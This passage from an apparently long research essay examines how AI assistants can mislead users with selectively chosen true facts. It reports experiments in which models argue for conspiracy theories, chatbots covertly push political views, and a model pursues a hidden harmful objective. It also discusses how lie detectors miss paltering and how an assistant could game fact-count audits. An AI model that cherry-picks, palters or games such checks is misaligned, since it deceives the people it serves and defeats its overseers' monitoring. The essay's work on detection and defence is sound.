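The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o isn't randomised, either. The researchers recruited separate groups for the two experiments, with average ages of 59 and 48, and didn't preregister the experiment that required accuracy. The age difference probably matters little, since age didn't reliably predict how much people changed their minds.

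#### Was a bias involved?

The experiment did not test which bias, if any, changed people's minds. Participants might have shown selection neglect, made a sensible inference from a source they had some reason to trust, or remembered the most vivid claims.

With the standard model, participants rated the version arguing for the theory as no more biased than the one arguing against it. This suggests they made no large allowance for one-sidedness, but the ratings don't measure selection neglect. Participants had also been warned in the consent form only that information might be inaccurate, not that it might be incomplete.

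They also rated the standard model as more informative and less adversarial when it argued for the theory. A developer who trained on such ratings would reward the model for arguing the wrong side. But in the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, overall ratings were higher for the models arguing against the theories, so this is weak evidence about what training on ratings would reward.

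Selective truth may be harder to correct than lies. Participants who had heard the standard model argue for a theory then had a second conversation, in which another model rebutted the false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 15.4 points, to slightly below its starting level. This correction relied on rebutting specific falsehoods, and an argument made of true claims would contain few of them.

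#### Newer models

Costello and colleagues also tested four of the most advanced models available at the time, without requiring them to be accurate. Three of them mostly argued for the theories when told to, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. In the fact-check, 40.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's claims for the theories were rated false, compared with 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude had the largest effect, at 23.2 points, despite making the smallest share of false claims. A higher share of false claims therefore didn't guarantee a larger effect, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

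By contrast, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to argue for it. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. It avoided misleading people mostly by declining the task, so its results don't show how persuasive it would be if it used selected truths. The researchers didn't repeat the accuracy requirement with any of these four models.

### Covert argument in everyday use

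Participants in these conversations had agreed to discuss a conspiracy theory, but people using a chatbot for everyday tasks may never raise the subject it is set up to argue about. Velez and colleagues studied this situation with 3,160 registered voters, who first spent four weeks getting used to the researchers' chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

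The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, the covert effect was just large enough to detect, at 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

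The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade because it mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. When it came up, the sentences about it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received the covert arguments because of the experiment, the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

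These results are reassuring about a chatbot that tries to slip politics into conversations about other subjects, but less so about the repair assistant, because a customer who asks about a firm has already raised the subject and every answer could influence the decision.

In the covert conversation, the chatbot argued for one side without revealing its aim. It sometimes acknowledged a benefit of basic income before arguing against the policy, much as Dziuda's strategic speakers admit some bad news. But it's unclear whether this was selective truth, since nobody required the chatbot's claims to be true and the researchers don't report a fact-check. Because the open conversation was also one-sided, the gap between 1 point and 21 reflects how much argument people received and how openly the chatbot made it, not the difference between a selected message and the full record.

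Velez and colleagues first ran a shorter test that is closer to selective truth. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some only the case that social media benefits mental health and gave others a balanced account of its benefits and harms. The difference between the two groups was 0.17 standard deviations, a rough measure of the belief gap that uses the balanced account in place of the full record.

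The two groups differed mainly in their beliefs about harm. People who heard only about the benefits were less likely to agree that too much social media harms young people's mental health, or that scientists consider it harmful. They were not significantly more likely to agree that it helps people stay connected to friends and family. We would expect this if leaving out the harms affected people's beliefs more than praising the benefits did.

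As in the main experiment, the researchers don't report checking whether the chatbot's claims were true. They also didn't preregister this test. The effect faded to 0.10 standard deviations after three weeks and 0.03 after nine, when it was no longer statistically significant. That fading would do little to protect a repair customer, who might hire the firm the same day.

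## How a detector could find selective truth and the bias it uses

Detectors built to catch false statements do worse on misleading true ones. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested truth probes, simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. Probes trained on single statements flagged 79–84% of lies but only 47–57% of misleading truths, depending on the model.

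The probes did better when trained on question-and-answer pairs. They flagged 64–83% of the misleading truths, and false alarms on honest answers fell from 18–28% to 5–19%. But some of the misleading answers were easy to spot next to the question. For example, one answered a question about what hippos eat with a true statement about the prey of African predators. "The last three jobs worked" looks much more like an answer to a question about recent failures, so a probe might miss it.

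*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., 2026), a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, notes that a lie detector "only scores assertions", while a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. The study's trained detectors struggled even with unfamiliar lies. The chance that a detector scored a random lie higher than a random truth was 0.95 for kinds of lie it had trained on but only 0.70–0.75 for new kinds. A detector trained on examples of cherry-picking might similarly fail to recognise paltering.

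Training also requires examples with reliable labels. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack enough such examples of strategic deception, because it's hard to tell whether a model has a deceptive aim, is reacting by reflex or is playing a role. A detector of selective truth can avoid some of this difficulty by examining the evidence behind a message, the pattern across many messages, or the effect on listeners. Any of these could show that an assistant misleads people, even if its intent remains unknown.

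### Comparing a message with the full record

A detector that has the full record can look for omitted facts that would change the message's conclusion. Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, built a system of this kind for political claims, called TRACER. It takes a claim and a set of relevant evidence, and works in four steps:

1. It sorts the evidence into facts that the claim includes and facts that it leaves out.
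2. It infers what the speaker wants people to conclude.
3. It lists the assumptions behind that conclusion, and asks whether the conclusion would still be plausible if each one were false.
4. It looks for omitted facts that bear on the important assumptions, then labels the claim true, half-true or false.

An ordinary fact-checking system labelled the claim "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher" as true because bills had risen. TRACER inferred that the speaker was blaming Obama's policies, found that rates had risen faster under Bush, and changed the label to half-true.

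In the repair case, the message is that the firm did five jobs well, which implies that it's a good firm. That conclusion assumes the other jobs went about as well. The 14 failures show that they didn't, so a detector that has the file should catch the omission.

Tang and colleagues tested TRACER on 2,000 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Adding it to an existing system raised the share of half-truths found from 38% to 67%. Of the claims the combined system labelled half-true, 55% had that rating from PolitiFact. The F1 score, which combines these two measures on a scale up to 100, rose from 44.4 to 60.5. The combined system found about 271 half-truths, missed 135, and wrongly labelled 219 other claims half-true.

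The ratings don't correspond exactly to selective truth. *The Missing Parts* counts PolitiFact's "half true" and "mostly true" claims as half-truths and its "mostly false" claims as false. But on the rating scale in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), a "half true" claim is only partially accurate, and a "mostly false" one contains some truth but ignores critical facts. So some of the half-truths may contain errors, and some of the "false" claims may mislead mainly by omission.

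TRACER also had the advantage of evidence from PolitiFact's own articles, where a journalist had already found the facts that mattered.

### How many other choices would support the claim?

When the record consists of numbers, a detector can check how unusual the speaker's selection was. Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2020), in *On Detecting Cherry-picked Trendlines*, study claims that compare two points in time. They ask how many other reasonable pairs of points would support the same claim:

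support = (valid pairs that back the claim) ÷ (all valid pairs).

In Ann Arbor, Michigan, the average temperature was 66°F on March 15, 2012, but 58°F on August 18. Someone could use these two days to argue that summers in the northern hemisphere are colder than winters. Asudeh and colleagues compared winter and summer temperatures within each city in a large weather dataset. Fewer than 1.8% of the valid comparisons supported the claim. The share was under 0.01% in Vancouver and about 10% in Beersheba, Israel.

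A system like this can also suggest a better claim. *MithraDetective* (Nagafuchi, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a web application that uses the method and gave "Detroit summers are colder than winters" a support of 0.001. It found that winters were colder than summers by between 1.55 and 41.55 degrees in 99.5% of comparisons.

The same idea applies to the repair firm. Of the 15,504 ways to choose five jobs from the file, only six consist entirely of successes, so a report of five successful jobs has a support of about 0.0004. The palter about the last three jobs needs a different set of alternatives. If the fourth most recent job failed, a statement that the last *n* jobs all worked is true for only three of the 20 possible values of *n*, so the support is 0.15.

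Someone has to decide which alternatives are reasonable. The weather test defined winter as December 1 to March 1, which excludes March 15, the date in the original example. That choice makes little difference here, but others are harder. Rudy Giuliani claimed that adoptions in New York City rose by 65 to 70 percent when he was mayor, but he was comparing 1996–2001 with 1990–1995, and he took office in 1994. A checker would have to decide which years count as before and after, and how long each period should be. Asudeh and colleagues leave such decisions to someone who knows the subject.

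High support doesn't guarantee a fair message, either. A politician might correctly report a fall in unemployment but wrongly take credit for it. *On Detecting Cherry-picked Generalizations* describes how an overall figure can also mislead by hiding large subgroups in which the claim is false. For example, a firm might have a good overall record because it fixes hundreds of taps, while most of its boiler repairs fail. *Perturbation-based Detection and Resolution of Cherry-picking*, by Asudeh, Wu and colleagues, extends the support measure to other kinds of selection, but the measure still needs a set of alternatives to compare.

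### Which omissions matter?

Every short answer leaves something out, so a detector that flagged every omission would be useless. TRACER tests each assumption partly to avoid this. Without that test, its F1 score on half-truths rose slightly, from 60.5 to 61.2, but its average score across all three labels fell from 65.7 to 61.7 because it raised more false alarms.

False alarms could be a bigger problem in everyday use than these scores suggest, because only 93 of the 2,000 test claims were rated true, whereas most of an assistant's answers may be fair. If 50 of 1,000 answers are misleading, a detector that catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the fair ones would raise about 88 alarms, 48 of them false.

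No summary is perfectly neutral, so a detector could compare an answer with several fair summaries and flag the answer only if it left listeners with a belief outside the range those summaries produced.

People can also disagree about what an answer should have included. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) gives several definitions of bias from missing context. One covers articles that leave out facts a reasonable reader would need to interpret the main claim fairly. Another covers articles that give one side little space or a weaker explanation. Suppose an article reports that a city's spending on administration rose by 20%, but doesn't mention that the city had reclassified part of its budget. The article is biased under the first definition but perhaps not under the second, since there may be no dispute about the budget.

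For the repair firm, it is reasonable to count a fact as relevant if it could change whether a customer hires the firm. This is similar to how regulators judge an advertisement by its net impression. It still leaves room for disagreement, because a customer with a broken boiler needs to know about failed boiler repairs, but one with a dripping tap may not.

Human judges should be more reliable if they can see the record. The people who agreed so poorly about paltering in *Machine Bullshit* saw only the question and the answer. When Tang and colleagues inspected 50 labels that said whether a claim included or omitted a piece of evidence, human judgments matched 88% of them. This is encouraging, but it's easier to tell whether a fact is missing than whether its absence matters.

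### When nobody has the full record

The repair firm's file belongs to the company that runs the assistant, so an outside checker may not have it. A language model's general knowledge is a poor substitute. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models that relied on what they already knew scored only 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 when rating claims, and extra reasoning added 0.06 on average. Newer models may know more, but their general knowledge wouldn't include how a particular firm's last 20 jobs went.

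A detector can sometimes use other people's accounts in place of the record. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) compares news stories about the same event and looks for important statements that the story under review leaves out but others include. The method doesn't yet cover overemphasis, so it would miss salience manipulation. It would also miss a fact that every outlet had left out.

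*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) also uses surrounding news coverage to infer what a story omits. When no such coverage is available, it uses a language model to simulate the omitted information. This improved detection of misinformation, but a simulated omission isn't evidence that something is missing, since the model could easily describe a botched boiler repair that never happened. It therefore helps if the detector describes the fact that appears to be missing, as the system in *Latent Causal Void* (2026) does, so that someone can check whether it is real.

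A message can also contain clues to its own omissions. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes a German newspaper's report on a survey about the public broadcaster ARD. The newspaper said that only half of those surveyed thought ARD's programmes were politically balanced and that 22% thought they leaned left, which leaves about 28% of the answers unaccounted for. Other clues include missing context for statistics and the complete absence of opposing views.

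The assistant's report has a similar clue, because it mentions five successful jobs without giving the total. A detector could ask how many jobs the firm has done. It shouldn't conclude that the report is misleading, because the assistant might know of only five.

### Auditing the selection policy over many answers

Comparing one answer with the record can't always show how the speaker chose the facts. An assistant that describes five successes may have looked for good news, or it may have picked the five most recent jobs, which happened to go well. An auditor can investigate this by giving the assistant many files whose contents the auditor knows. The auditor can invent these files, so the test works even when the real record is unknown.

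For each file, the auditor marks every relevant fact as favourable or unfavourable, asks the assistant about the firm, and notes which facts it mentions. Suppose the files contain 100 facts of each kind and the results are as follows:

| | Mentioned | Omitted | Odds of a mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable facts | 80 | 20 | 4 to 1 |
| Unfavourable facts | 20 | 80 | 1 to 4 |

Dividing the odds for favourable facts by the odds for unfavourable ones gives an odds ratio of 4 ÷ 0.25 = 16. An assistant that treats both kinds alike should have an odds ratio of about 1, however short its answers are. The audit therefore distinguishes brevity from one-sidedness, which is hard to do from a single answer.

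With 100 facts of each kind, the standard 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio runs from 8 to 32. With ten of each kind and the same proportions, it runs from about 1.8 to 143, so the auditor would know very little about how one-sided the assistant was. Both intervals are too narrow if facts in the same answer tend to appear together.

A high odds ratio could still have an innocent explanation, such as the favourable facts being more important or more recent. To check, the auditor could swap the outcomes in each file, so that every success becomes a failure and vice versa. An assistant that reports the five most recent jobs would still report the same five, while one that looks for successes would switch to different jobs.

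#### Finding out whom the selection favours

An assistant that tells customers what they hope to hear could pass a simple audit. Suppose it talks to equal numbers of hopeful and doubtful customers, and the auditor checks 100 favourable and 100 unfavourable facts for each group. It tells hopeful customers 80 favourable facts and 20 unfavourable ones, and does the reverse for doubtful customers. Over both groups, it mentions 100 of the 200 facts of each kind, so the odds ratio is 1.

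The auditor can detect this by sorting facts by whether they support the customer's existing view. The assistant mentions 160 of the 200 facts that do and 40 of the 200 that don't, so the odds ratio is 16 again. This result would show that the assistant varies its selection to suit its customers, but not that the customers have confirmation bias, since the same selection can mislead unbiased people too.

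#### What an audit can miss

Counting facts can't detect salience manipulation, so the auditor would also have to check which facts come first and how many words each receives.

An assistant could also improve its odds ratio by mentioning trivial faults. A report that described five successful repairs and five occasions when the van arrived late would look balanced to an auditor who counted every fact equally. The auditor should therefore give more weight to facts that matter more to the customer's decision. The weighting would be especially important if a developer trained the assistant to do well on the audit, since training would reward any easy way to pass.

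*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a detector to work out a speaker's aims from a whole conversation. It uses games of Avalon, in which two of the five players are secretly saboteurs. The players' 5,000 statements include cherry-picking, half-truths and misleading emphasis as well as outright lies. The detector assesses what each player might want the others to believe, then names the likely saboteurs. After training on these games, a small model outperformed three frontier models at this task and matched Claude Opus 5.5.

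Games are useful because researchers know who the saboteurs are. But a detector can identify a saboteur from votes and failed missions without recognising any misleading statement, so the results don't show how well it detects selective truth. An assistant that drifted into reporting good news because customers liked it might also look quite different from a player who was trying to win.

### Testing what listeners believe

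Finding out whether a message exploits a bias requires examining its effect on listeners. Researchers could randomly assign people to read either the selected message or a plain account of the full record, then ask both groups how likely the firm is to be good. The difference between the groups' average answers is an estimate of the belief gap.

Other groups could receive the selected message with one change. If a change shrinks the gap, it suggests how the message was misleading people:

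| Change | What a smaller gap would point to |
|---|---|
| Disclose how the speaker chose the facts | Selection neglect |
| Ask the question that the speaker evaded | A misleading implicature |
| Reorder the facts, or describe them all equally plainly | Availability bias |
| Test listeners with the opposite prior belief | Confirmation bias |

#### Dividing up the repair customer's gap

Here is a constructed illustration, using the earlier calculation for the repair firm rather than measurements of real people.

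| What the customer receives | Belief that the firm is good | Gap from the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Five successes | 0.986 | 0.985 |
| Five successes and the selection policy | 0.567 | 0.566 |
| All 20 results | 0.001 | 0 |

Disclosing the policy removes 0.418 of the 0.985 gap, which we can attribute to selection neglect. The other 0.566 remains because evidence is still missing. (The two parts don't quite add up to the total because of rounding.)

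But splits like this can depend on the order of the changes. If the customer saw all 20 results first, the whole gap would disappear and disclosing the policy afterwards would change nothing, so selection neglect would seem to account for none of the gap. One solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages over the possible orders. It attributes 0.209 of the gap to selection neglect and 0.775 to the missing evidence. Neither split is uniquely correct, so researchers should say which order they used.

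The share also depends on how we measure belief. Disclosing the policy closes 42% of the gap if we measure belief as a probability, but 36% if we use the logarithm of the odds, so that each success or failure counts equally.

The method also works for the answer that discloses everything but describes the successes vividly. With the earlier figures, describing every job equally plainly might lower the customer's belief from 0.16 to 0.035. That would remove about 0.125 of the 0.159 gap, and the rest would come from ordinary forgetting.

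#### What a smaller gap shows

A change that shrinks the gap doesn't prove that the listener had a bias. Telling customers how the assistant chose the jobs corrects anyone who neglected the selection, but it also gives new information to anyone who had good reason to think the jobs were a fair sample. The 0.418 in the illustration measures selection neglect only if the customer already had reason to suspect the policy.

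Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a group that receives only the reminder suggested earlier, that the firm has done other jobs. If only the full disclosure lowers people's confidence, the problem was probably that they didn't know the policy.

The same caution applies to paltering. A direct answer to a question about the last ten jobs would shrink the gap, but it would also add facts. Researchers could measure how much the original reply's implication misled people by asking them what they thought the reply meant before the assistant answered the follow-up question.

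People with different prior beliefs can reach different conclusions from the same evidence without confirmation bias. Suppose one customer initially puts the probability that the firm is good at 0.5 and another puts it at 0.2. If both take the five successes as a fair sample, both should multiply their odds by 69, which brings them to 0.986 and 0.945. Researchers should therefore check whether the evidence changes one customer's odds much more than the other's, rather than compare their final beliefs. Even a large difference might be reasonable if the doubtful customer had grounds to distrust the source.

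Average answers can also hide differences between customers. Many of Enke's participants either corrected fully for the selection or ignored it. If customers did the same, a disclosure could work very well for some of them and do nothing for the rest.

#### A test of disclosure

Disclosing manipulation can greatly reduce its effect on people. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Some participants used an interface that identified and explained manipulative tactics and revealed the model's hidden incentives. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those of participants without the interface.

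The tactics were emotional, so the study didn't test selective truth. The interface also gave several disclosures at once, so the overall result doesn't show which of them helped. Participants who received the disclosures rated the model as less reliable and its advice as harder to act on, so some of them may simply have become more suspicious of everything it said.

A test of selective truth should therefore also attach the disclosure to fair messages, to check whether it helps people tell good firms from bad ones. If a warning lowered people's belief in a bad firm from 0.986 to 0.567, but had the same effect on their belief in a good firm that the assistant had described fairly, it would protect customers of bad firms by making good firms harder to recognise.

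How a detector presents its findings also matters. In a preliminary study with 12 people, participants rarely used a panel that listed every tactic the interface had detected, and called the amount of information overwhelming. They preferred short labels next to the relevant messages. People might also ignore a detector that answered each cherry-picked report with a long list of omissions.

#### Can language models stand in for people?

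Testing people is slow, so developers may want to use language models as simulated listeners. Before releasing an assistant, a developer could show the same message to thousands of them, varying their prior beliefs and the disclosures. But a simulated listener might not make human errors. It could reread all 20 jobs without getting tired, or recognise a cherry-picked report because it had learned about cherry-picking in training. It might also make errors that people don't.

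Developers could check this by giving simulated listeners tasks with existing human results, such as Enke's. If the simulated listeners always corrected fully for the missing numbers, they would not reproduce human selection neglect. Developers should also use new numbers, since the model's training data may include descriptions of the original experiment.

Even if simulated listeners matched people well on number tasks, they might not match them on questions about repair firms. They are probably most useful for finding messages worth testing on people. If a message doesn't seem to affect them, that is weak evidence that it wouldn't affect people.

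Berger suggests looking inside the assistant for a model of the listener. Researchers have found that language models represent other agents' beliefs as well as what the models themselves represent as true. A probe could compare the two and flag an answer if the assistant's representations indicate that it would leave the listener with a false belief. This would cover misleading truths as well as lies. It would miss an assistant that had learned to report good news without representing the effect on customers, and it's still uncertain whether these representations of belief drive a model's behaviour.

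### Letting an opponent supply the omitted facts

Another remedy is to let a second speaker argue the other side. When the assistant mentions five successes, an opponent with the same file can reply that 14 jobs failed. The customer then has the missing facts without having to detect the omission or correct for it.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to supervise AI systems. Its first experiment was a pure case of selective truth. A classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, which two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing. The debaters argued for different digits and chose pixels to win, but they couldn't lie about any pixel. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% with pixels from the debate.

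Early experiments with human judges had mixed results. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that reading a single exchange of arguments didn't help people answer difficult questions about a text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues allowed longer debates about stories that the judges couldn't read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing one expert argue for an answer that was wrong half the time.

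Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help. The results show that debate can help a less informed judge, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from revealing omissions, because the debaters could make false claims as well as select true ones.

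#### Debates about half-truths

*Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a newer system that uses debate to detect omissions. One language model plays a politician who builds the most persuasive case for a claim, and another plays a scientist who looks for missing or selectively presented context. A third judges whether the claim is true, half-true or false. All three models use the same evidence.

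One claim was that the boxer Wladimir Klitschko had auctioned his Olympic medal to raise money for the children of Ukraine. He had, but in 2012, long before the war that began in 2022. A single model and a conventional debate between an advocate and a critic both labelled the claim true. In the debate that included the politician and the scientist, the judge rated it half-true because it misled people about the timing.

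On the PolitiFact claims, the debate raised the F1 score for half-truths from 51.1 to 61.1 when the models had all the evidence. When the system had to search for evidence and might not find the crucial facts, the score rose from 41.5 to 56.5. But on another set of claims, with a label that covers conflicting evidence as well as cherry-picking, the debate scored only 23.8. The two rival systems scored even lower, so the problem seems to be hard for all three. These tests used small or older models, and current ones may do better.

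The debate format may not explain all of the improvement. In a smaller test with 150 claims, one debater scored almost the same on half-truths as two did (60.0 and 60.2). Adding a third debater lowered the score for true claims from 46.8 to 30.0. Tang and colleagues note that critics sometimes raise minor objections that persuade the judge to label a true claim half-true. Other detectors raise false alarms too, and here they arise because a critic whose job is to find omissions can nearly always find one.

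#### Giving both sides enough time

An opponent can also cherry-pick. Suppose each side may mention only five jobs, so one debater reports five successes and the other reports five failures. A customer who simply counted them would stay at a belief of 0.5, although the record in the original file supports 0.001. The customer would hear the same debate about a firm with 14 successes and 6 failures, where the record supports 0.999, and so couldn't use the debate to tell the bad firm from the good one.

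The debaters need enough time for one of them to run out of evidence. In the original file, the firm's defender runs out after citing six successes, while the critic can list 14 failures. Letting either side state the totals is quicker, provided the customer can check them. RADAR's results also suggest that extra rounds help when evidence is incomplete. Scores improved from one round to three and changed little after that.

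Debate can correct the customer's belief without identifying the bias that distorted it. Once the opponent reveals the 14 failures, a customer who had failed to consider that the facts were selected and one who had sensibly trusted a false assurance should both conclude that the firm is bad. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask what each believed before the opponent spoke, and why.
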